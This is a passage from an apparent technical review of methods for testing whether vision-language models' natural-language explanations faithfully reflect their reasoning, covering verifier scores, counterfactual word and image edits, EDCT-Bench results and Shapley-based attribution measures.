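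When participants saw only the explanation, they correctly judged 59.1% of the A-OKVQA answers as right or wrong, excluding "unsure" replies. When they also saw the product of Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness, labelled as the AI's confidence, their accuracy rose to 70.2%. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 60.7% to 45.3%, and the share of right answers they rejected fell from 14.0% to 8.7%.

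Other participants saw a random number in place of the score. Their accuracy was 59.9%, so the improvement did not come from just displaying a number. The random number did make people more suspicious, and they accepted only 50.7% of the wrong answers but rejected more of the right ones (18.0%). General caution could therefore explain about ten points of the 15.4-point fall in wrongly accepted answers. Unlike the random number, the real score also helped people recognize correct answers.

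Showing participants the Visual Fidelity score alone raised their accuracy to 62.9%. Accuracy was higher, at 68.6%, when they instead saw a description of which claims the verifier had and had not confirmed. On VizWiz, the same description raised accuracy from 59.4% to 69.1%. Showing the Contrastiveness score led to higher accuracy (64.1%) than listing the rival answers that the explanation also supported (61.3%).

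The benefit may be smaller in practice. He and colleagues drew 50 possible sets of questions and kept the one with the lowest calibration error. They wanted a representative set, but this choice may have inflated the scores. They also recruited graduates through an online platform and left extensive testing with blind and low-vision people to future work.

### A signal of correctness is not a measure of faithfulness

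All of this evidence concerns whether the answer is correct or whether the explanation is a good one for that answer, and the two scores, however refined, could not show what led the model to the answer.

Both scores depend only on the image, the question, the options, the answer and the text of the explanation. The model that cites steam but answers "Yes" whenever it sees a cup therefore gets the same scores as one that relies on the steam. To tell them apart, a tester would have to run the models again on a changed image or examine their internal computations.

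Testing a score by whether it is higher for correct answers can favour one that marks down faithful explanations. When the model mistakes the white curtain for steam, an explanation that cites steam is faithful, but the verifier finds no steam and Visual Fidelity is 0. If the drink is in fact cold, the validation counts this as a success because a wrong answer got a low score. The low score is useful to someone deciding whether to trust the answer, but a developer who wants to know why the model failed would be wrong to discard the explanation.

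He and colleagues mostly present their scores as cues for trust, which the evidence supports. But they also write that generating the answer before the explanation ensures the explanation "truly reflects the model's own line of thought". The procedure doesn't ensure this, because an explanation written after the answer can be any justification that fits that answer.

Uppaal and colleagues found that whether a VLM's final answer was correct was only weakly related to whether the steps in its chain of thought were true of the image. A model can describe the image accurately and then reason badly, or invent a detail and still choose the right option. The researchers therefore compared their judge's output with human labels of the steps.

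Two annotators and several VLM judges labelled chains of thought for 300 questions. The agreement statistic was an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 0.93 on which steps were about the image but only 0.69 on whether those steps were true. An older model, LLaVA-NeXT, reached 0.54 and 0.45. Agreement rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69, when Claude described the image in detail before judging, but fell to 0.65 when it was also asked for its reasons. This is more direct evidence about grounding than a correlation with correct answers, but neither shows why the model answered as it did.

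### What the explanation leaves out

Visual Fidelity starts from the explanation's own claims, so a model can raise its score by making fewer and safer ones. Contrastiveness penalizes this only if the missing detail would have helped to exclude another answer. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, work in the opposite direction, from the image to the explanation. Their score, Concept Attribution, is the share of relevant visual concepts that the explanation covers:

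S_CA(I, Q, E) = Σ_c M(c, E) / |C(I, Q)|

C(I, Q) is the set of concepts relevant to the question, and M(c, E) is 1 if the explanation mentions concept c and 0 otherwise. GPT-5.4 takes the image, the question and the options, and lists up to seven visible facts that would help answer the question. It then checks the explanation for each fact, accepting paraphrases, and quotes any matching passage.

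For the cup, the list might contain "steam above the cup" and "coffee machine dripping behind the cup". "Steam is rising from the cup" would score 1/2, and "There is a cup on the table" would score 0 despite its perfect Visual Fidelity. But the list contains details that GPT-5.4 selected as relevant, and the VLM may have relied on something else. For example, a model that answers "Yes" to every cup would score 0 if its explanation truthfully said so.

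*ExCritique* is also the name of an interactive tool that displays this score together with Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness. Sixteen participants, mostly PhD students, looked for faulty explanations or questionable scores, spending ten minutes with the tool and ten minutes with a spreadsheet-style display of the same information. They found an average of 2.44 potential problems when using the tool and 1.69 when using the spreadsheet (p = .04). They opened about six examples with each display, and the difference was not significant.

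Nobody checked independently whether these problems were real. Since both displays included Concept Attribution, the study also can't show that the new score improves on the old ones. The faults that participants found in all three scores are the study's most useful result for this question.

Some of the listed concepts seemed irrelevant to participants, and one participant objected that all concepts counted equally. In one example, a VLM had to name the relationship between a cow and a sheep. It answered "symbiotic" when the correct answer was "competitive". Its explanation mentioned both animals, so Concept Attribution was a perfect 1.000, even though their presence doesn't show how they interact. Visual Fidelity was 0.333, partly because a single picture can't confirm general claims about grazing. Contrastiveness was 0.479 because the entailment model rated both relationships as strongly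 supported.

Five participants saw explanations from which masking had removed the evidence. In an example about the colour of a shirt, the answer options were colours, so masking removed the words that the explanation relied on. The explanation's Contrastiveness of 0.001 seemed deserved because the VLM had wrongly called a black shirt white, but a correct explanation that only named the colour would have lost its evidence in the same way. Hossain and colleagues therefore advise against treating such a score as definitive.

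Another way to detect omissions is to compare an explanation with facts that people have already recorded about the image. *AnomalyJev* (2026) scores explanations of anomalies in inspection images. A program turns each explanation into a fixed list of claims, without seeing the image, and records which attributes the explanation does not mention. It then compares the list with labels for the image. This is safer than letting a model decide what matters, and it requires no reference explanation, but every image needs annotated attributes, which few collections of everyday photos have.

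### How much a judge gains from seeing the images

Visual Fidelity and Concept Attribution both rely on a model that looks at the image. Zou and colleagues tested how much VLM judges use the image when choosing the better of two answers. They ran six judges with and without the image and measured how often each agreed with human preferences. On one benchmark, GPT-4o scored 66.5% with the image and 65.5% without it. The image added less than three percentage points for every judge on that benchmark and less than five on another.

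The judges tended to pick the answer with more detail, whether or not it was true. In about a third of cases on the first benchmark, people had preferred the less informative answer. When Zou and colleagues raised this share to half, the judges' accuracy dropped to around 55%, close to guessing. The judges could often detect the error, since they tended to answer the original question correctly when asked it directly.

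That last result supports the design of Visual Fidelity, where the verifier answers a narrow question about the image and has no richer-sounding alternative to choose. It is less encouraging for methods that use a judge to give an overall grade. Zou and colleagues improved their judges by having them first correct both answers against the image and then compare the originals with the corrected version.

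*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) had VLMs classify a new picture after seeing a few labelled examples, then explain the choice in formats ranging from ordinary prose to formal logic. A judge graded each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. The judge saw the new picture but, to save computation, not the labelled examples.

To test whether seeing the labelled examples changes the grades, the researchers had a second judge, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, grade 3,504 explanations twice, once with only the new picture and once with the labelled examples as well. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.627 for local discriminativeness (whether an explanation names features that separate the chosen class from the others), 0.562 for coverage of the important concepts, and 0.427 for freedom from hallucination (whether every claim is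 visible in the image). The average grade for local discriminativeness moved by only 0.049 points.

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that judges need all the images to assess hallucination and coverage, but not to assess discriminativeness. The first half of this conclusion is doubtful because conciseness had an even lower correlation, 0.316, although a judge needs no images to see that a text is wordy. The researchers attribute this low correlation to the judge's difficulty grading explanations in formal logic. Without those explanations, however, the correlation for conciseness was still only 0.37, and the one for following instructions fell from 0.339 to 0.30. The judge may be inconsistent. A repeat run with identical images would have shown how much of the disagreement was noise.

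Local discriminativeness resembles Contrastiveness and was also higher when the VLM had classified the picture correctly. Its correlation with accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.35 for three of the four formats and 0.21 for formal logic. However, the judge was given the picture and the predicted class, so it may have recognized some wrong predictions and scored their explanations lower, despite an instruction to ignore correctness.

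The researchers also graded 192 explanations themselves, with two people grading each one. The main judge's ranking matched theirs fairly well for coverage (0.741) and local discriminativeness (0.656), but poorly for hallucination (0.376) and counting accuracy (0.234). They attribute the low hallucination figure to a lack of variation, since most explanations scored close to 5. That is reasonable, but a sample with so few false claims can't show how well the judge would catch them.

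## Editing the visual evidence an explanation cites

A tester can check whether the cited evidence influenced the answer by changing that evidence and asking the model again. Researchers first did this with text, where a program can insert a word exactly as intended, and later with photographs, where the edit itself can go wrong.

### Inserting words into a text

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted words into a text until a model's answer changed. They then checked whether the model's new explanation mentioned any of those words. In one example, the model compared a description of a man in a black suit, playing with his symphony orchestra, with the sentence "A tall person in a suit." It answered that the description neither confirmed the sentence nor ruled it out. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit",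 the model's answer became "contradiction", but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person." The word "blue" had changed the answer and the explanation left it out, so the researchers counted the explanation as unfaithful. Their rule is:

If f(x′) ≠ f(x) and W ∩ E′ = ∅, then E′ is unfaithful

Here x is the original text, x′ is the text with the words W inserted, f gives the model's answer, and E′ is the explanation of the new answer. The middle condition means that W and E′ share no words.

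Atanasova and colleagues trained a small language model to propose word insertions that would change the answer, and they also tried random adjectives and adverbs. They used the datasets e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE, the last of which asks a model to pick which of two sentences defies common sense. For the worst-performing model on each dataset, the two methods together exposed an unfaithful explanation for 37.0% of the e-SNLI items, 51.9% of the ComVE items and 59.0% of the CoS-E items. These figures are not overall rates of unfaithfulness, because more attempts per item could uncover failures that the search missed.

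An inserted word can also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the text. Atanasova and colleagues expected this to be rare but did not test it. They argued that the explanation should mention the word anyway, since inserting it changed the answer.

### Weighing the size of the effect

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in this test. A model that repeats its whole input as its explanation will always mention the inserted word, so it gets a perfect score without revealing which words mattered. The test also checks only whether the answer changed, not how much its probability changed. Raising an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as a change of answer, while raising it from 1% to 49% does not.

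Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) measures the size of each effect as the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before and after the insertion:

TVD = ½ × Σₐ |P(a) − P′(a)|

P(a) is the probability of answer a before the insertion and P′(a) is its probability afterwards. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.25 and that of "No" rises from 0.05 to 0.75, the distance is ½ × (0.70 + 0.70) = 0.70. The tester tries many insertions and then calculates

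CCT = corr(TVD, m)

where m is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't, and corr is the ordinary Pearson correlation. A positive score means that explanations mention influential words more often than words with little influence. Repeating the whole input earns no credit, because m is then always 1.

The two tests can give very different results. On the older test, post-hoc explanations from Llama 2 70B did best on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, where they left out only 24.1% of the insertions that changed the answer, compared with 29.3% on e-SNLI. But the correlation was much lower on ECQA (0.083) than on e-SNLI (0.411). The ECQA explanations were wordy and mentioned most inserted words, whether or not they had any effect.

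The correlation requires answer probabilities, which companies do not always release. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), a study of 75 language models, replaced the distance with a record of whether the answer changed. This version accounted for 92% of the variation in the original score. Larger models were more faithful on every measure in the study. The researchers also showed that a correlation depends on how often the edits change the answer, which random insertions rarely do. Correlations based on different sets of edits are therefore hard to compare.

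Both versions check only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, so an explanation that uses the word in a nonsensical argument still counts as mentioning it, while one that uses a synonym does not.

### Removing objects from photographs

Süss (2026), in *Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations for Vision Language Models*, a diploma thesis at TU Wien, adapted both tests to images. An automated process removes an object from a photo to produce a pair of pictures. The two resulting measures are the visual counterfactual test (vCT) and the visual correlational counterfactual test (vCCT). Translated directly from the text versions, their formulas are:

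vCT = Σᵢ dᵢmᵢ / Σᵢ dᵢ

vCCT = corr(TVDᵢ, mᵢ)

Here dᵢ is 1 if removing object i changes the answer and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ is 1 if the explanation mentions the object. The text tests insert a word and check whether the new explanation mentions it. Under this translation, the object is present only before the edit, so mᵢ has to refer to the explanation of the original answer.

Suppose a photo shows a steaming cup, a saucer, a kettle and a spoon. The tester removes the steam, saucer, kettle and spoon one at a time from the original photo and gets distances of 0.70, 0, 0.10 and 0. Only removing the steam changes the answer. If the explanation is "Steam is rising from the cup", vCT is 1 and vCCT is 0.99. If the explanation also mentions the saucer, vCT is still 1 but vCCT falls to 0.51, because removing the saucer had no effect. A real test would pool results from many photos, since four removals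 are far too few for a reliable correlation.

Süss applied the tests to seven VLMs on SNLI-VE, the set of photos and sentences to which e-SNLI-VE adds explanations. Scores were generally high, but the models repeatedly gave unfaithful explanations, and Süss concludes in the thesis that the explanations are "often but not always faithful". A high vCT alone would be weak evidence of faithfulness, since a model can raise it by naming everything in the picture.

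In the thesis, explanations written after the answer were more faithful than reasoning written before it. Siegel and colleagues (2024) found the same on e-SNLI, which uses the same kind of task in text form. All three sizes of Llama 2 had a higher correlation on e-SNLI when they answered first, but on ComVE when they explained first. The better order therefore seems to depend on the task.

### Letting the explanation choose the edit

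In the tests above, the tester picks an edit and checks whether the explanation mentions it. This is good at exposing influences that an explanation leaves out. In Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT), the tester instead edits something that the explanation cites and checks whether the model responds sensibly. This can expose cited reasons that made no difference.

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) introduced the method in a workshop paper, *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. A year later, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, from a team that includes all three, revised the method and added a benchmark, EDCT-Bench. In the revised procedure, a VLM first answers a question about an image. The tester then asks for its reason in the same conversation, so the explanation is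 post-hoc.

A separate language model reads the explanation and extracts the visual concepts cited in support of the answer. A concept can be an object or an attribute, such as a car's red colour. The language model selects the two most important concepts and writes an editing instruction for each, covering what to keep, what to change, how to blend in the change and what to avoid. An image editor applies one instruction, then applies the other to the edited image.

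Image editors sometimes alter more than they should, so a program checks where the picture changed. It locates the object named in the instruction and outlines it. For an added object it draws the outline on the edited image, and for a removed or modified one it uses the original. The program lines up the two images and calculates two shares:

r_in = changed pixels inside the outline / all pixels inside the outline

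r_out = changed pixels outside the outline / all pixels outside the outline

An edit passes if r_in is above 10% and r_out is below 30%. The editor retries each failed edit once. About a fifth of these then pass, and the researchers exclude the rest from the score.

The VLM then answers the original question about the edited image and explains its new answer. An LLM judge gives two scores of 0 or 1. Answer consistency (AC) is 1 if the new answer makes sense given the edit. Explanation faithfulness (EF) is 1 if the new explanation relies only on evidence that is still valid. The overall result, the counterfactual consistency score (CCS), is the average product of the two:

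CCS = (1/k) × Σᵢ ACᵢ × EFᵢ

where k is the number of edits. Because of the multiplication, an edit contributes to the score only if the VLM gets both the answer and the explanation right.

### The cup after two edits

Suppose the photo now shows a steaming cup under a coffee machine. When asked whether the drink is hot, the VLM answers "Yes" and explains, "Steam is rising from the cup, and fresh coffee is pouring into it from the machine." The extracted concepts are the steam and the machine.

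The editor erases the steam. The VLM still answers "Yes", but now explains, "Fresh coffee is pouring into the cup from the machine." The running machine is enough to support the answer, so AC is 1. The explanation no longer mentions steam, so EF is also 1 and the product is 1.

The editor then replaces the machine with a vase of flowers, leaving the steam erased. Nothing in the picture now suggests a hot drink, but the VLM gives the same answer and the same explanation about the machine. AC and EF are both 0, and so is the product. The score for the original explanation is

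CCS = (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) / 2 = 0.5

A test that required the answer to change after every edit would penalize models for having several good reasons. But if the VLM had kept citing steam after the editor erased it, the product would have been 1 × 0 = 0, even though "Yes" was still defensible.

Ding and colleagues used a stricter criterion in the workshop version. They expected a small change to any feature an explanation cited as decisive to change the output in a predictable way. That is reasonable when the feature really is decisive, but explanations often list several features without indicating whether each one is needed.

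In one real example from *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, a VLM dated a street photo to the 1950s because of its cars. When the editor replaced them with cars from the late 1990s, the VLM changed its answer to the 1990s and cited a silver sports car, earning a score of 1. In another example, a VLM identified a sport as rugby from the oval ball. When the editor replaced the ball with a round football, the VLM still answered "Rugby" and still described the ball as oval, earning a score of 0.

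### Results on EDCT-Bench

EDCT-Bench contains 300 image-question pairs. OK-VQA, whose questions about everyday photos require outside knowledge, supplies 160 of them. Another 80 come from the driving dataset DriveLM, and 60 come from 3DSRBench, which covers spatial relationships such as which way an object faces. The researchers tested six VLMs. They used Qwen3-235B as the concept extractor and judge and FLUX.2 Max as the editor in the configuration they report for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Brackets in the table contain 95% confidence intervals.

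| VLM | Overall score | OK-VQA | DriveLM | 3DSRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.44 [0.38, 0.49] | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.47 [0.41, 0.53] | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.47 [0.42, 0.53] | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.51 [0.45, 0.57] | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.57 [0.51, 0.62] | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 [0.55, 0.65] | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

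These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores do not show how the leading VLMs of late 2026 would do.

Spatial questions were the hardest for every model. There were only 60 of them, so the estimates are rough; Gemma's interval, for example, runs from 0.12 to 0.34. The order of the models also changes between datasets, and many of the overall intervals overlap. Gemini's lead over Gemma is clear, but its lead over GLM is uncertain.

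Explanations failed more often than answers. After a single edit, answer consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 and explanation faithfulness from 0.46 to 0.62. Gemma's answers made sense after 62% of the edits, but its explanations were acceptable after only 46%. The models sometimes updated their answers but still cited evidence that the editor had removed.

The researchers also asked the judge for an overall grade from 1 to 5, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. The grade gives partial credit for a vague but acceptable explanation. Graded scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.60, and models differed less than they did on the stricter binary score.

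In the workshop study, scores on 120 OK-VQA questions ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini scored lower on EDCT-Bench, but the questions, judge, editor and scoring rule had all changed, so the lower score doesn't mean that it became less faithful.

### Changing the judge, the editor and the run

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with different combinations of tools to measure how much the score depends on them. One language model both extracted the concepts and judged the results.

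| Extractor and judge | Image editor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.61 [0.56, 0.67] |
| Qwen3-235B | FLUX.2 Max | 0.60 [0.55, 0.65] |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.53 [0.47, 0.59] |
| GPT-5.2 | FLUX.2 Max | 0.54 [0.49, 0.60] |

Changing the editor moved the score by about 0.01, while changing the language model moved it by 0.06 to 0.08. The language model both chooses the concepts and edits and does the judging, so the larger shift could come from different choices or from stricter judging. With GPT-5.2, Gemini scores below the 0.57 that GLM received in the main results, but GPT-5.2 might have given GLM a lower score too, so this doesn't show that GLM is ahead. Scores are comparable only when the same tools produced them.

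The workshop study had a similar problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674 when Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the concepts and judged the results, but 0.555 when Qwen3-235B did both with the same editor. Ding and colleagues took this as a reason to use the more powerful language model. The judge may also have favoured answers from a model in its own family. The study gives no scores for the other VLMs under the Qwen judge, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

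Scores also vary between runs because the language models and the editor can produce different outputs each time. Over five runs of the full benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.578 with a standard deviation of 0.036. Its score of 0.60 in the main results table comes from one of these runs. If GLM's score varies by a similar amount, the difference between the two models would typically shift by about 0.05 from run to run, which is more than the 0.03 gap in the table. The researchers describe the aggregate score as stable, which is fair for the general finding that the models often fail, but less so for small differences between models.

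Two people checked a sample of 128 edits and Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses to them. The two annotators and EDCT were all able to score 100 of these cases. The annotators agreed on 88, and EDCT matched their shared verdict on 83 of those. If about 60% of the cases passed, as in the main results, two raters would agree about 52% of the time by chance, so 88% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.75.

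The 94.3% agreement on those 88 cases excludes the ones that people found hard to judge. One annotator also scored 12 cases that the other did not. The published totals imply that EDCT agreed with this annotator on 92 of the 100 shared cases but only 7 of these 12. Twelve cases prove little, but they suggest that the automatic score is less reliable when an edit is hard to assess. The figures also cover only one VLM and one judge, and agreement with people shows that EDCT applies the rubric much as they do, not that the rubric measures faithfulness.

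### When the edit does not do what the instruction asked

The program that checks the edits measures only where the picture changed. If the editor turned the steam into a pale smear, the edit would still pass, because enough pixels would have changed in the right place. The 30% limit for the rest of the picture is also loose enough that the editor could add a steaming kettle in the background, which might make the drink look hot again.

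Two annotators judged whether each of the 128 edits was valid. The program agreed with one in 115 cases and with the other in 122, while the annotators agreed with each other in 111. This is reassuring, although high agreement is easy to reach if nearly all the edits were valid.

An undetected invalid edit can distort the score because the judge does not look at the image. The judge is given the editing instructions and the VLM's answers and explanations, and is told to assume that every edit was carried out. If some steam remains and the VLM correctly mentions it, the judge will conclude that the VLM cited something that had been removed. The EDCT-Bench paper suggests giving the judge scene descriptions that people have verified, which would reduce this problem but bring back some human labour.

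### What a low score can mean

The researchers treat a failure as behavioural evidence of a faithfulness gap, though a model can also fail because it misperceives the edited image. They take a pass to show only that the test detected no inconsistency, and they do not claim to recover the model's internal reasoning.

VLMs often fail to notice when a familiar thing looks unusual. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images in which the second had an unexpected number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. People counted correctly on 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Average accuracy across 16 VLMs fell from 91.6% to 49.5%, and in 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number for that object. Newer models had the same weakness. Anthropic's Sonnet 5, released in 2026, fell from 96.9% to 47.5%.

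The models overlooked missing parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when the researchers had removed something, compared with 22% to 36% when they had added something. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that VLMs missed removals even when they could compare the two images directly. They showed 12 VLMs an original photo and an edited copy together and asked for the differences. The models each reported only 21% to 50% of the removed objects.

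A similar drop occurred with EDCT-Bench's own edits. Qwen3-VL-8B had to count the axles of vehicles in 48 driving images and reply with only a number. Its accuracy was 69.0% on the originals and 34.5% on the edited versions. It gave no explanations in this test, so an unfaithful explanation cannot account for the drop. The errors suggest a model may fail EDCT because the edited images are hard for it to read. The low scores on 3DSRBench are ambiguous for the same reason.

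Suppose the editor erases the steam from a photo that contains no other evidence of heat, and the VLM outputs the same explanation as before: "Yes, steam is rising from the cup." The VLM may have used the visible steam the first time and relied on an expectation of steam the second time, in which case its original explanation was faithful. Or it may never have used the visible steam, and mentioned steam both times because cups of coffee usually steam, in which case the original explanation was unfaithful. Both possibilities produce the same text and the same score of 0.

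Some evidence suggests that the models' visual encoders register details that aren't reflected in the answers. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), VLMs counted the legs of altered three-legged and five-legged animals with 2.12% accuracy, while a simple classifier trained on the visual encoders' output reached 95.26% on leg counting. Alzahrani and colleagues likewise found that the models' internal activations contained part of the evidence they needed, and that warning the models that some pictures had been altered raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. Such failures seem to come more from reliance on prior knowledge than from an inability to detect the details, which makes it more reasonable to suspect that an explanation is unfaithful. Still, a model may use visual evidence in ordinary photos and rely on prior knowledge only when a picture is strange.

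As a control, the tester could show the VLM the edited photo in a new conversation and ask only, "Is steam rising from the cup?" If the answer is no, but the VLM's explanation of why the drink is hot cites steam, simple misperception is an unlikely cause. If the answer is yes, the tester should set the case aside or report it separately.

If a VLM doesn't notice that an object is missing in the object-removal tests and repeats its answer, dᵢ is 0 and the case is left out of vCT. EDCT counts the same mistake as a failure whenever the edit should have changed the answer. This may partly explain why the thesis reports generally high scores and EDCT-Bench does not, although the tasks and models also differ.

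Another difficulty is that EF grades the explanation of the new answer, while the tester set out to examine the explanation of the original one. EF therefore largely checks visual grounding in the edited image. Suppose the VLM changes its answer to "No" when the steam is removed, but wrongly explains, "The steam from the cup is only faint." AC is 1 and EF is 0, so the combined score is 0, even though the change of answer supports the original claim that the steam mattered. Because the combined score hides this case, researchers should report AC and EF separately, as the EDCT-Bench team does.

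The choice of test cases also limits how far the averages generalise. The researchers chose questions that would prompt descriptive explanations and have answers sensitive to visual changes. For the driving images, they favoured scenes in which a change should logically alter the answer. These cases make an informative stress test, but a score of 0.60 does not mean that 40% of a model's explanations in everyday use are unfaithful. Excluding failed edits narrows the sample further, to evidence that current image editors can alter cleanly. For example, recolouring a traffic light is easier than changing a person's posture without disturbing the rest of the scene.

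Since the edits come from each model's own explanations, no two models face quite the same test. One VLM may cite the oval ball and another the players' clothing, and the first edit may be much easier to notice than the second. The researchers acknowledge that the difficulty may vary in this way. Developers can't easily train a model to pass a fixed list of edits when the edits depend on its explanations, but a difference between two models may reflect what their explanations mentioned as well as how they responded to the edits.

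A pass doesn't prove that the VLM used the evidence it first cited. Suppose a VLM answers "Yes" because it sees a coffee cup, but cites steam in its explanation. The editor replaces the steam with a heap of ice cubes. The VLM now answers "No" and correctly cites the ice, so it gets full marks. But the ice alone may have changed the answer. Erasing the steam without adding anything would test the original explanation better, though VLMs overlook this kind of edit most often.

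## Measuring reliance on the image and on the text

The tests that erase steam or swap a ball depend on an image editor, which may change too much, and on a VLM that detects the change. Two other approaches don't need the editor. The first, attribution, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. The second withholds a whole input, such as the photo, asks the model what difference it would make, and then supplies it to measure the actual difference.

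### Dividing the credit among the inputs

*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) measures reliance with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. For a VLM, the players are parts of the input and the payout is the probability the model assigns to its answer. The Shapley value of a part is the average change in that probability when the part is added, taken over every order in which the parts could be added.

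In the cup example, let the photo and the question be the only two players. A tester hides one or both and records the probability of "Yes":

| Visible input | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Photo only | 0.55 |
| Question only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.95 |

The photo adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes after the question, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.10. The question adds 0.30 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, so its value is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.45, which is the rise from 0.50 to 0.95. Neither value includes the initial 0.50, since the model produces that without the photo or the question.

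For n inputs, the value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out j, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are visible. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before j.

Every text token and every image patch is a player. With 36 of each, there are 2⁷² possible groups, or nearly five sextillion. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore sample 2n + 1 groups at random, where n is the number of players. That is 145 groups in this case, so the published values are estimates.

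### From single values to shares

Researchers had previously measured reliance on the image by removing it and seeing how far accuracy fell. Parcalabescu and Frank object that this confuses relying on an image with reading it correctly. A model that misreads the photo and answers wrongly will probably be wrong without the photo too, so accuracy does not fall and the photo seems irrelevant. The method also fails when the task is to say whether a caption fits a picture, because a model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a picture of a dog will reject it again without the picture. Results based on accuracy had also conflicted on whether models relied more on text or on images.

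Their own measure, MM-SHAP, adds up the sizes of the Shapley values for each kind of input:

Φ_text = Σ |φⱼ| over the text tokens, Φ_image = Σ |φⱼ| over the image patches

Text share = Φ_text / (Φ_text + Φ_image)

Image share = Φ_image / (Φ_text + Φ_image)

In the example with two players, the text share is 0.35 / 0.45, or 78%, and the image share is 22%. The formula ignores plus and minus signs because the model is still using a patch that lowers the probability of an answer. If one patch adds 0.15 and another subtracts 0.05, the image's influence is 0.20, even though its net effect is 0.10.

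Parcalabescu and Frank first applied MM-SHAP to older models that score or classify an image and a text without writing sentences. CLIP used the two inputs about equally, LXMERT leaned towards the image and versions of ALBEF leaned towards the text. A VLM that writes sentences needs an extra step, because each input has a separate Shapley value for every token the model produces. In their later study of such models, Parcalabescu and Frank scale the values for each output token and then average them:

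rⱼₜ = φⱼₜ / Σᵢ |φᵢₜ|

cⱼ = (1/L) × Σₜ rⱼₜ

Here t is a position in the output and L is the number of output tokens. The average cⱼ then replaces φⱼ in the formula for the shares.

A long prompt might get a larger share simply because it has more tokens, so they cut the image into roughly as many patches as there are text tokens. This is a sensible convention, but a text token and an image patch are not naturally equivalent. A share of 78% is therefore more useful for comparing two outputs of one model than as an absolute quantity. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which concerns attribution for VLMs that reason before answering, treats fairness between image and text as an additional difficulty for these models.

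### Comparing the answer with the explanation

Two outputs may have the same image share and still depend on different parts of the image. CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank developed for text-only models, compares the contributions input by input. If C_A is the list of contributions cⱼ to the answer and C_E is the list for the explanation, the score is their cosine similarity:

CC-SHAP = (C_A · C_E) / (‖C_A‖ × ‖C_E‖)

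It runs from −1, when the contributions are exactly opposite, to 1, when they are in the same proportions.

Take the model that answers "Yes" whenever it sees a cup but explains, "Steam is rising from the cup." Its contributions might be as follows:

| Input | To the answer | To the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with the cup | 0.6 | 0 |
| Patch with the steam | 0 | 0.6 |
| Question | 0.4 | 0.4 |

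The image share is 60% in both columns, so MM-SHAP is the same for both. CC-SHAP is (0.4 × 0.4) / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.16 / 0.52, or about 0.31. This score is low because of the mismatch between the two patches.

Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP, like the behavioural tests, as a measure of self-consistency rather than of faithfulness.

### Results for four VLMs

Their study of VLMs covers four models with 7 billion parameters each, released between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 100 random examples from each dataset. These are the results for VQA v2:

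| VLM | Text share, answer | Text share, post-hoc explanation | Text share, chain of thought | CC-SHAP, post-hoc | CC-SHAP, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The models relied more on the text than on the image throughout. The text's share of the answer was at least 84% for every model and dataset. Its share was always lower in explanations, by 1 to 30 percentage points, so the image counted for more there. The drop was generally larger for chains of thought than for post-hoc explanations, although LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral was an exception on VQA.

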